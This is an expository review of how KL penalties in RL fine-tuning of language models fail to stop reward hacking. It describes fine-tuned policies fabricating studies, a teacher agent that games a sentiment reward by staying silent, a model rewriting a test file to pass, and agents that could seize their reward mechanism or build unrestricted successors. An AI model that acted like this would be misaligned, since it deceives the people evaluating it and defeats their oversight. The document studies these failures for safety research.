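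Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the result to text generation. They first multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its score, as before. The divergence between the new and original distributions is the sum of the divergence between their score distributions and the divergence between responses that share a score. The second part is zero because responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities. They then define each next-token probability as how often that token follows the text so far in the new distribution. A policy that samples with these probabilities reproduces the new distribution exactly, and the token divergences add up to the same small total.

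Such a policy raises a token's probability to the extent that the token makes a score above t more likely. Suppose the opening sentence of an answer determines whether it will cite a fabricated study, and every answer with the fabrication scores above t. The policy then only has to make openings that lead to the fabrication slightly more likely, and the tokens after them add nothing to the penalty.

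The theorem assumes that adding a token has a deterministic result and that the score depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions fit a model that writes a single response, but not an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably, because the agent cannot choose the probability of every sequence of events.

### What happens to true utility

Kwa and colleagues show that a high proxy reward at very low divergence can't come from good outputs if the true utility V is light-tailed and the error X makes the reward heavy-tailed. As the divergence goes to zero, the average proxy reward can then go to infinity, but the average true utility approaches its level under the reference because a small divergence can change a light-tailed average only slightly.

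They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization has achieved nothing, though the average output need not be harmful. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the three policies with the t⁻³ tail can differ from the reference in average utility by at most 1.45σ, 0.55σ and 0.02σ, in either direction. The theorem and this corollary do not require V and X to be independent.

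Suppose the assistant's reward is the number of people who share its answer. Most answers get a handful of shares, but a sensational fabrication might get a million. The third policy in the table gives ordinary answers 99,999 times out of 100,000, in the same proportions as the reference, and a widely shared fabrication the other time. Someone who reads a thousand random answers has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual, but a service that gives ten million answers a day would publish about a hundred such fabrications daily.

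Average behavior stays extremely close to the reference, and borderline answers are no more common than before. Flagrant violations are still rare, but they are ten trillion times as frequent as before. Whether this counts as keeping a margin depends on how much harm each violation does. If that harm is great enough, V is no longer light-tailed.

The corollary does not apply when utility is heavy-tailed. Even at a small divergence, a policy can then put a little probability on extremely good or extremely bad outputs, just as it can on extreme errors. Average utility could therefore rise without limit, or fall without limit if the lower tail is heavy. Predicting the result requires knowing how utility and error vary together, and in particular how good the highest-scoring outputs are.

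### Selecting outputs by their reward

Kwa and colleagues test whether this weakness is specific to KL divergence by using a different model of optimization, which has no penalty. It draws outputs from the reference policy and keeps only those whose reward reaches a threshold t. The 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* had introduced this version of the problem.

Besides independence of V and X, the theorem for this model requires three conditions. The average of V must be finite. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for it. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average utility of the outputs that pass approaches the plain average of V as the threshold rises, so selecting harder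 for reward eventually brings no benefit.

This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far from the center. An output with utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. If the error has the t⁻³ tail and the threshold is 1,000, an output with a utility of 2 is only 0.6 percent more likely to pass than one with a utility of 0, so passing gives almost no information about utility. With a standard normal error and a threshold of just 10, the output with a utility of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass. The full proof also rules out extreme utility among the outputs that pass, by showing that a very large utility, or a moderately large utility together with a moderately large error, is much less likely than a single huge error.

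Utility can rise before it falls as selection for reward gets stronger. In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly drew N outputs and kept the one with the highest reward, for values of N from 1 to 65,536. In all cases but one, they gave utility twice the standard deviation of the error, to represent a proxy that is usually quite good. With normally distributed errors, utility rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student t errors, utility began to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations and peaked near the largest N in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, utility never rose significantly above zero. Modest selection worked well in most of these cases, so a developer who tested only modest selection would have had no warning of the later decline.

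The independence assumption is the weak point of this theorem. In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the reviewer calls it implausible because proxies usually fail when optimization reaches situations unlike those people chose them for. The reviewer's example is an expert who can judge ordinary research proposals but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. According to the essay itself, independence fails in real life, for instance because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. This objection doesn't affect the theorem about KL divergence.

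The essay also describes a more favorable case, in which utility has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error. Strong selection then yields high utility with almost no extra error, so heavy tails in a reward are harmful only when they come from the error.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem about KL divergence proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow than that divergence goes to zero. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* supports this view by citing a finding by Gao and colleagues that, for a given level of optimization, reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than choosing the best of several samples. Ordinary training does not keep divergence nearly as low as the policies in the theorem do.

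Training also can't reinforce an output until it has sampled it. With the t⁻³ tail, two million samples from the reference would include about two that score above 100, and the chance of even one above 1,000 would be about 0.2 percent. In the example with a tail of exp(−√t), training would in practice never sample an output that scores above one million, since the reference would produce one about once in 10⁴³⁴ tries.

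Training could still reach rare, extreme outputs in stages if moderately extreme outputs lead to more extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues demonstrate this by training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, on a deliberately flawed reward. They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to meet a target. The proxy reward was an ordinary reward model's score, treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its completions were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

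Each additional "the" increased the reward, so the model could reach the extreme by small steps. There may be no such path to a fabricated study that spreads widely, because a slightly fabricated study need not get a slightly higher reward. The theorem also describes a policy that is ordinary on almost every sample, whereas the late completions in the experiment were visibly degraded. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result, and they don't claim that heavy-tailed errors must produce it.

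If training has to sample extreme outputs, developers have a chance to notice them. An output that scores a million when others score around 1.5 is easy to find in a log of rewards, even if it is one of 100,000 and random reading would miss it. This defense requires developers to examine the highest rewards as well as the average. It would fail if the model inferred how the reward was computed and produced an extreme output without having tried one in training, but that is much more speculative. It would also be less useful if the highest-scoring outputs looked like legitimate successes, as a widely shared answer might.

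### Why capping the divergence or the average reward can make things worse

According to Kwa and colleagues, two changes to the objective that seem cautious make low-divergence policies more attractive. One is to let the benefit of average reward level off, which makes the objective σ(E_π[r]) − β·KL(π‖π₀), where σ is a function with an upper limit. (They print a plus sign before the divergence and omit β, but a plus sign would reward the policy for moving away from the reference.) Once the average reward is high, raising it further adds almost nothing, and the policy can improve only by reducing its divergence. In the worked example, the policy would keep its average reward at about 16.5 and raise the threshold from 100 to one million, which cuts its divergence from 1.06 nats to 0.0003. All near-optimal policies then have about the same true utility as the reference.

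The other change is to cap the divergence, or to adjust β to meet a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. For this case Kwa and colleagues offer no proof, only a toy model in which a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the divergence has reached the cap, exploits can become more extreme only if they also become rarer or ordinary responses get worse. When exploits already supply most of the reward, making them slightly rarer lowers the reward much more than making ordinary responses a lot worse. Optimization therefore lowers the quality of ordinary responses, and Kwa and colleagues think true utility is likely to end up near its level under the reference.

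A simple calculation supports the direction of this argument. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the cap is 1 nat. If the policy uses the whole nat to improve quality, average utility rises by at most √2, or about 1.4. If it uses the nat on outputs that score above 1,000 in the t⁻³ example, it can produce them about 6 percent of the time and gain about 89 points of proxy reward. A higher threshold would increase the gain further. An optimizer that could find these outputs would therefore maximize proxy reward by using almost none of the budget on quality, and this would remain largely true under a smaller cap.

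Limiting the score of each individual output, unlike limiting the benefit of the average, bounds the reward. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart and restores the exp(R/β) cap, with R as the new range. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can misrepresent what designers want when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing far beyond the limit, because it receives the same reward as for a loss at the limit.

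## The case that a learned reference policy does not rule out what its demonstrators would never do

The limits on rare outputs all start from an output's probability under the reference policy, so relying on them means assuming that this probability reflects how trusted people behave. That assumption can fail because the reference is a model trained to predict what people write, and it can give noticeable probability to acts that none of those people would ever perform. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell make this argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their argument works even when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't require heavy-tailed rewards.

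### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose a trusted coin always lands tails. A predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias will, after 198 tails in a row, assign heads a probability of 1 in 200 on the next toss. Here the coin is the trusted policy τ and the predictor is the imitation π₀. The usual training objective is to minimize KL(τ‖π₀), and by that standard the imitation is excellent. The divergence averages over the trusted policy's outcomes, which are always tails, so it is only ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats.

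If the trained policy π copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from the imitation is zero, but its divergence from the coin, KL(π‖τ), is infinite, because π sometimes produces heads and the coin never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* states this as its first proposition: the trained and trusted policies can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the trained policy is infinitely far from the trusted one.

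The fine-tuned policy's KL divergence from the real coin is infinite only because the coin never lands heads, but it would still be much larger than the divergence from the imitation if heads were extremely rare. Fine-tuning could raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 5 percent with a divergence of 0.07 nats from the imitation. If the real coin landed heads once in a trillion tosses, that same policy would be 1.18 nats from the coin, about 17 times its divergence from the imitation.

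An actual language model is an even looser imitation. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it learns to predict every kind of person in its training text, and a prompt tends to evoke one of those personas. Some of those people forge citations, but Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell set this problem aside by assuming demonstrators who can at least be relied on to avoid the particular outcome the designers fear.

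### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator and measures simplicity by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The complexity of an event is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and reports whether the event has occurred.

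*Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian prediction that favors short programs. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be generating the data. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. In the theorem, this predictor is given a record in which trusted people chose the actions, and its forecast of their next actions is the reference policy.

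### A program that waits for something new

Let E be an event that has never happened in the record, such as the first question about a disease named last week. By the theorem, once E occurs, some policy earns almost the maximum expected reward, and the length of a description limits that policy's KL divergence from the imitator. The proof follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and from then on follows a policy π* that earns almost the highest expected reward.
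2. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward, set a target and search for a policy that reaches it. Let Δ be the largest number of bits that this can add.
3. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original.
4. Until E occurs, a twin and its original make identical predictions, so the data change both weights by the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same.
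5. When E occurs, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict π* from here on, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it.
6. The log ratio of π* to the imitator is then never more than Δ·ln 2, and neither is its average. The divergence is at most 0.69 nats per bit of Δ.

(The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it. That gives 1.44 nats per bit, which is valid but looser.)

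This limit covers all of the policy's actions after E, however many there are. The first few reward-seeking actions are unlikely under the imitator and can account for most of the divergence. But they are also evidence for the twins, so Bayes' rule shifts weight to the twins, and further reward-seeking actions become likely. The policy can also copy the imitator until E occurs and still have its whole budget at that point.

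This limit applies however well the demonstrators behaved. Suppose scrupulous researchers wrote every answer an assistant's reference policy learned from, and none of them ever invented a study. Their answers still don't cover the new disease, so they can't rule out a program that predicts honest answers on every earlier topic and whatever pleases reviewers on this one. The exp(R/β) cap from the case for the penalty still holds, but it limits how far fine-tuning can raise the imitator's rate of inventing studies, which can be well above zero even when the demonstrators' rate is zero.

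How much the theorem threatens a KL budget used in practice depends on the size of Δ, for which the researchers give no figure. They describe its fixed part as small: code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But under the proof's upper bound, a budget of 10 nats covers a description of only 14 bits, and 20 nats covers 29. If the whole description took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, though the true divergence could be lower. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 693 nats subtracts 69 points from the objective, far more than a single answer with a reward between 0 and 1 could offset. An agent that can gain up to one point per step for 10,000 steps would need an advantage of only 0.007 points per step to offset it. A budget of 0.1 nats per step would add up to 1,000 nats over those steps. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for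 a chatbot that writes one answer.

The theorem also shows only that near-maximal reward is within reach, and it is a separate assumption that pursuing that reward would cause harm. The researchers have in mind an agent in the real world that could get the highest possible reward by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it and preventing people from interfering. They assume that the agent is capable enough to recognize such strategies and that no harmless strategy earns as much. The theorem's "expected reward" is also an expectation under Solomonoff induction's forecast of the world. That forecast may be as uncertain after an unprecedented event as the forecast of people's actions, so a plan with high expected reward could fail in reality.

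### Why more data helps so slowly

As a record of past events grows, it becomes harder to find a new event that is simple to describe. Almost everything is new to a baby in its second month, but something new to a middle-aged person usually takes longer to describe. Since Δ includes the description of E, one might hope that a longer record would make Δ much larger, and so make a larger KL budget safe.

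The second proposition in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* undermines this hope. It shows that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "this is step T", which first occurs at step T and has essentially the same complexity as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a later step that is easy to describe.

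Such a step may lie far beyond the life of any agent, which weakens the proposition as a practical warning. But a much shorter wait is nearly as effective, because there is a power of two between any step and twice that step, and describing it requires little more than its exponent. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2⁴⁰, and the number 40 takes six bits. The complexity of the simplest new event therefore grows roughly like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, provided the agent can wait until its record doubles. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

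No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so all of this is about an ideal. The researchers defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If such reasoning goes wrong, there is reason to worry about learning systems as they become more careful. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) cite recent work suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. Neither point shows that a real language model assigns measurable probability to programs that wait.

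### A teacher rewarded for a cheerful student

The researchers tested part of the argument by fine-tuning a language model with a KL budget. The reference policy was the open model Mixtral-8x7B in its base version, which only predicts text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the trained agent wrote the teacher's lines and the base Mixtral model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored the reply between 0 and 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

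A fixed penalty on each token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when β was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that takes a KL budget for the whole episode as an input and is designed to stay within it. They raised the budget gradually over the first half of training, to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable in a study of strong optimization, but it leaves only six runs.

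The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the teacher can fit many empty replies into one episode by staying silent. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and an empty one took 8, 256 tokens would hold six ordinary exchanges, earning at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, earning 16. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could establish mutual silence and also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more rewards. A limit of 10 nats was too low for either the spacing change or reliable silence, but the agent used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

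Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the reference policy itself predicts another, so continuing adds little divergence. Part of the early divergence may have arisen because the fine-tuned policy was designed to use a sixteenth of its remaining KL budget on each token at the start of training.

A further test doubled the episode to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the lower average did not make the teacher behave more like the reference. Switching to empty replies used up divergence only once, and the longer conversation gave the teacher more time to benefit from it. The researchers advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

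They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The less optimized teacher won every comparison, by margins well outside the 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference and 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
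| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

### Whether people would ever have done it

The argument depends on how far the agent is from the people whose writing the model learned from. If an agent always did something that people do in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, its KL divergence from those people would be more than 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training text, although it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates that process.

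This inference requires silence to be almost certain under the agent. If half of the agent's episodes contained repeated silence and people's rate were one in 22,000, the event bound would guarantee a KL divergence of only 4.3 nats. To guarantee more than 10, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion. This is a real concern because the 10-nat agent was only moderately successful, so it may not have been silent in nearly every episode. The researchers also judged the human rate by intuition. Web text may well include blank worksheets and damaged transcripts in which one speaker's name follows another with nothing in between. Counting such passages in a training corpus would give better evidence than intuition.

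The experiment shows that a model gives enough probability to a simple, odd behavior for reinforcement learning to amplify it at a modest KL divergence, but it doesn't test the theoretical claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. Silence happened to be both simple and rewarding here, and the researchers acknowledge that being optimal is not what made it simple. Silence is also a mild failure, since a teacher who never answers would seem condescending but do no serious harm. Developers usually penalize distance from an instruction-following model, which may produce blank replies much less often than a raw text predictor, so the same behavior might require a larger KL divergence in ordinary RLHF.

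In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a reference policy that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. Their 3-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could also earn the reward by rewriting the test. They trained it with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and it hacked the test in more than 96 percent of cases at every setting.

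This is weak evidence about trusted demonstrators for two reasons. The demonstrations came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10 percent of them contained the hack, so the demonstrator did what the designers wanted to avoid. The penalty was also tiny. Even if the reference had hacked only once in a million attempts, making the hack certain would have required a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. At β = 0.01, that reduces the reward by 0.14 points, while a passed test adds 1.

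Damani and colleagues got much better results by using the same demonstrations differently. They trained a second network to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's outputs, then multiplied the reward by the network's estimated probability that an output was a demonstration. Hacking fell to 1 percent. The demonstrations therefore contained information that could discourage the hack, but the KL penalty at these settings made little use of it.

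Damani and colleagues say the penalty fails because it works token by token, and a hacked answer can reuse most of the reference's wording. A reply in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly argues that a model could write natural, well-formed paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should hack the reward. A penalty does leave room for this, but by the event bound, hacking can become common at a low total divergence only if the reference already gives it appreciable probability.

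### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is to keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to underestimate the probability of every action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrators, so it gives an act some probability if even one hypothesis allows it. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator what to do.

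Suppose that three equally weighted hypotheses remain about how honest researchers answer a difficult question.

| | Cite a real study | Admit uncertainty | Invent a study | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Ordinary imitator | 60% | 38.3% | 1.7% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

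The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a parameter. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the imitator keeps that hypothesis forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its set assigns. While the true hypothesis is in the set, that probability can't exceed the one the demonstrators give the action. Dividing by a smaller number makes the log ratio larger, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least its divergence from the demonstrators. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never invent studies, the imitator gives invention zero probability, and any policy with finite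 divergence from it must do the same. The researchers sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem. A travel agent picks four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, who leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. There are 531,441 hypotheses about how she chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of the steps that required a choice.

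Real demonstrators are far harder to describe. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and developers accepted a 1 percent risk of losing it, α would have to be below 8 × 10⁻³³. The imitator would then need to track hypotheses with almost no weight, and 100 bits is surely too few to describe how a group of people writes. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator is computable if every hypothesis is a program that runs in linear time, but that does not make it practical. The researchers who proposed the remedy know of no tractable approximation. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability among them, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible hypothesis.

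A pessimistic reference also needs people available to answer its requests. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so asking becomes rare, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, this condition would hold, and the policy would still make about 2,000 requests on average over a million steps.

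The most frequent objection in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is about usefulness. One comment is that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrators couldn't do themselves. A reply is that if past rewards are a guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. A third comment is that reward extends further than behavior, because people would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it resembled nothing they might do. The researchers concede much of this, claiming a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best performance possible.

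A further comment proposes applying the penalty at several scales, so that an output has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A silent teacher would stand out in a summary. But by the data-processing inequality, summaries of two policies' outputs can't diverge more than the full outputs do. Such a penalty could give more weight to changes that show up in summaries, but it couldn't reveal any difference from the demonstrators that the imitator's errors hide.

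### Using the same uncertainty to make an agent cautious

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a design that uses neither an imitator nor a KL penalty. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. In familiar situations, the agent's experience leads it to assign such losses a very low probability. After an unprecedented event, some short programs that fit all the data so far predict a reward of −L at every later step, just as the twins in the earlier theorem predict a sudden change in people's behavior. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent losses is enough to bring in the mentor.

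Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the complexity of an event and C is a constant, the optimizing part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has done so. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. Each additional bit of complexity doubles the L needed for this guarantee. For an event with a complexity of 100 bits, L would have to exceed 10³⁰ even if C were zero.

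The design is not computable either. It blocks harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, including any achievement that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

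## The case that the penalty measures distance from the reference and not from the prohibition

Even a reference that copied trusted people perfectly would leave a further problem, because the KL penalty contains no information about what the rules forbid. For each output y, it subtracts β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward. If the trained policy produces outputs a and b equally often, the penalty on b exceeds the penalty on a by

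β·ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)).

Only the reference's probabilities appear in this formula. Suppose the reference writes an honest answer as a sonnet once in a billion times and cites an invented study equally rarely. The penalty for making either one common is then the same. If the reference flatters the reviewer once in a thousand times, the penalty for making flattery common is 13.8β lower, because ln(10⁻³/10⁻⁹) is 13.8.

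Borderline outputs are usually more common in the reference than flagrant violations, because the reference was trained on human writing and people flatter and emphasize selectively far more often than they forge evidence. By the event bound, raising the flattering answer to half of all answers requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats, while raising the invented study to half requires at least 9.7.

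### What the price difference does to the assistant

Suppose the reference policy gives a borderline answer once in a thousand responses, a flagrant one once in a billion, and a plainly honest one otherwise. The rewards are 0 for honest answers, 0.5 for borderline ones and 1 for flagrant ones.

| Policy | Plain honest | Borderline | Flagrant | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 0 |
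| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0.002% | 0.5 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.05 | 4.2% | 93.7% | 2.1% | 6.6 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.02 | almost none | 0.001% | over 99.99% | 20.7 nats |

At β = 0.1, about two in 100,000 answers contain invented studies. A developer who checks only for those might conclude that the margin was intact, even though one answer in eight is now borderline. Flagrant answers grew by a factor of about 19,000, compared with 129 for borderline ones, but they started so low that they are still rare.

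An answer with reward r and reference probability q becomes about as common as honest answers when β falls to r/ln(1/q). This threshold is 0.072 for borderline answers and 0.048 for flagrant ones, so borderline answers catch up first. They are then the most common kind until β falls to 0.036, when flagrant answers overtake them.

A smaller penalty alone does not guarantee that borderline answers will be the most common kind at some β. If they earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.5, their quotient would be 0.043, and they would not be the most common kind at any β. If they earned 0.9, they would be the most common kind from β = 0.13 down to 0.007. The argument is therefore strongest where a borderline output earns most of the reward that a flagrant one would. Flattery and selective emphasis may well earn that much, since a hurried reviewer responds to how decisive an answer looks.

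### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Two older ideas in AI safety describe the same pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky set them out in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. *Edge instantiation* is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of the available options, where the goal the designers specified no longer matches what they want. When designers forbid one bad solution, an optimizer turns to the *nearest unblocked strategy*, which achieves much the same thing and falls just outside the ban.

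In the example, lowering β moves the policy to the extreme, where almost every answer cites an invented study. Now suppose the developers build a perfect detector for invented studies and give a reward of 0 to any answer that cites one. At β = 0.02, the policy's answers go from almost entirely flagrant to almost entirely borderline, and honest answers remain about one in 70 million.

Yudkowsky was concerned with advanced agents that search widely for the best option, and the KL penalty weakens that search. At β = 0.1, most answers stay honest with or without the detector. But the penalty also helps determine which unblocked strategy is nearest. Among outputs with similar rewards, the policy gives the most probability to those the reference already produces most often. For a vague rule, these are likely to be the familiar, defensible exceptions.

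### Equal rewards leave the reference's odds unchanged

The penalty has a more exact limitation when a violation earns the same reward as a correct answer. At the tilted policy, outputs with equal reward keep the probability ratios they had under the reference. If A is the set of all outputs to a prompt that earn a given reward, the probability of an output y within that set therefore stays the same:

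π∗(y | A) = π₀(y | A).

The optimal policy changes how often outputs at each reward level appear, but keeps the reference's mix of outputs within each level. If a tenth of the top-scoring answers mislead the reviewer under the reference, a tenth of them still do after training, at every β.

This is better than having no penalty, since pure reward maximization doesn't distinguish between outputs with equal reward and could produce only misleading ones. But violations can still become much more common even if the same share of approved answers mislead. Suppose reviewers approve 20 percent of the reference's answers, and a tenth of the approved answers mislead. With a reward of 1 for approval and β = 0.2, approval rises to 97 percent, and approved answers that mislead rise from 2 to 9.7 percent of all answers.

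Even the share of approved answers that mislead can rise when averaged over prompts, because the property applies to each prompt separately. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the reference's answers to an easy question, and 1 percent of those mislead. On a hard question, they approve 1 percent, and half of those mislead. Across both questions, 1.5 percent of approved answers mislead. After training at β = 0.1, reviewers approve nearly all answers to both questions, and the combined share rises to about 25 percent. Training doesn't change the share on either question, but it raises approval most on the hard one, where approved answers are more likely to mislead.

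The formula also holds back good outputs. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) derive the ratio for image generators in *GARDO* and point out that if two images have equal reward, the one that is much rarer in the reference stays much rarer. They argue that only outputs with a misleading proxy reward need the penalty. Their method applies it to roughly 10 percent of each batch, choosing the images that the proxy ranks far higher than two other reward models do. This choice depends on information from the extra reward models that the KL divergence doesn't contain, and it would miss any error that all the models share.

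The filter property describes the exact optimum, and a policy can depart from it on the way there. Moya and colleagues give a small example with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Under gradient flow without a penalty, the log odds of the hack against the correct response change at the rate

(1 − p)·(p_H − p_G),

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response, and p is their sum. Whichever accepted response is already more common pulls further ahead. A KL penalty doesn't oppose the first steps of this drift, because its gradient is zero at the reference. It pushes back only after the odds have moved.

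### Bad outputs that the penalty preserves

Even when the reward scores a violation lower, the penalty works against eliminating it. If a bad output scores d points below an ordinary one, the tilted policy multiplies its odds relative to the ordinary one by exp(−d/β), which is never zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) studies the resulting trade-off between a policy's average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and its probability of producing very bad outputs. The paper notes that a one-in-a-million failure matters for a model that answers billions of queries.

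How much the penalty preserves depends heavily on β. In one experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had rewards that usually ranged from about −10 to 10, and β was 2. At the optimum, if an output scores 10 points below an ordinary one, its odds relative to the ordinary one fall to 1/148 of what they were under the reference policy. In the other experiment, on a model with 135 million parameters, β was 0.2, and a gap of only 5 points would divide those odds by 72 billion.

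The penalty's pull toward such outputs is also weak. Removing an output that the tilted policy gives with probability p lowers the objective by −β·ln(1 − p), or roughly βp. With β = 2 and p = 0.001, the loss is 0.002 points. Deleting the bad outputs directly would barely lower the objective, so most of the trade-off in practice probably comes from how training works. Zhao and colleagues explain that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy samples it, which happens less often as the policy improves. Changing the reward to punish low scores more harshly usually reduces average performance.

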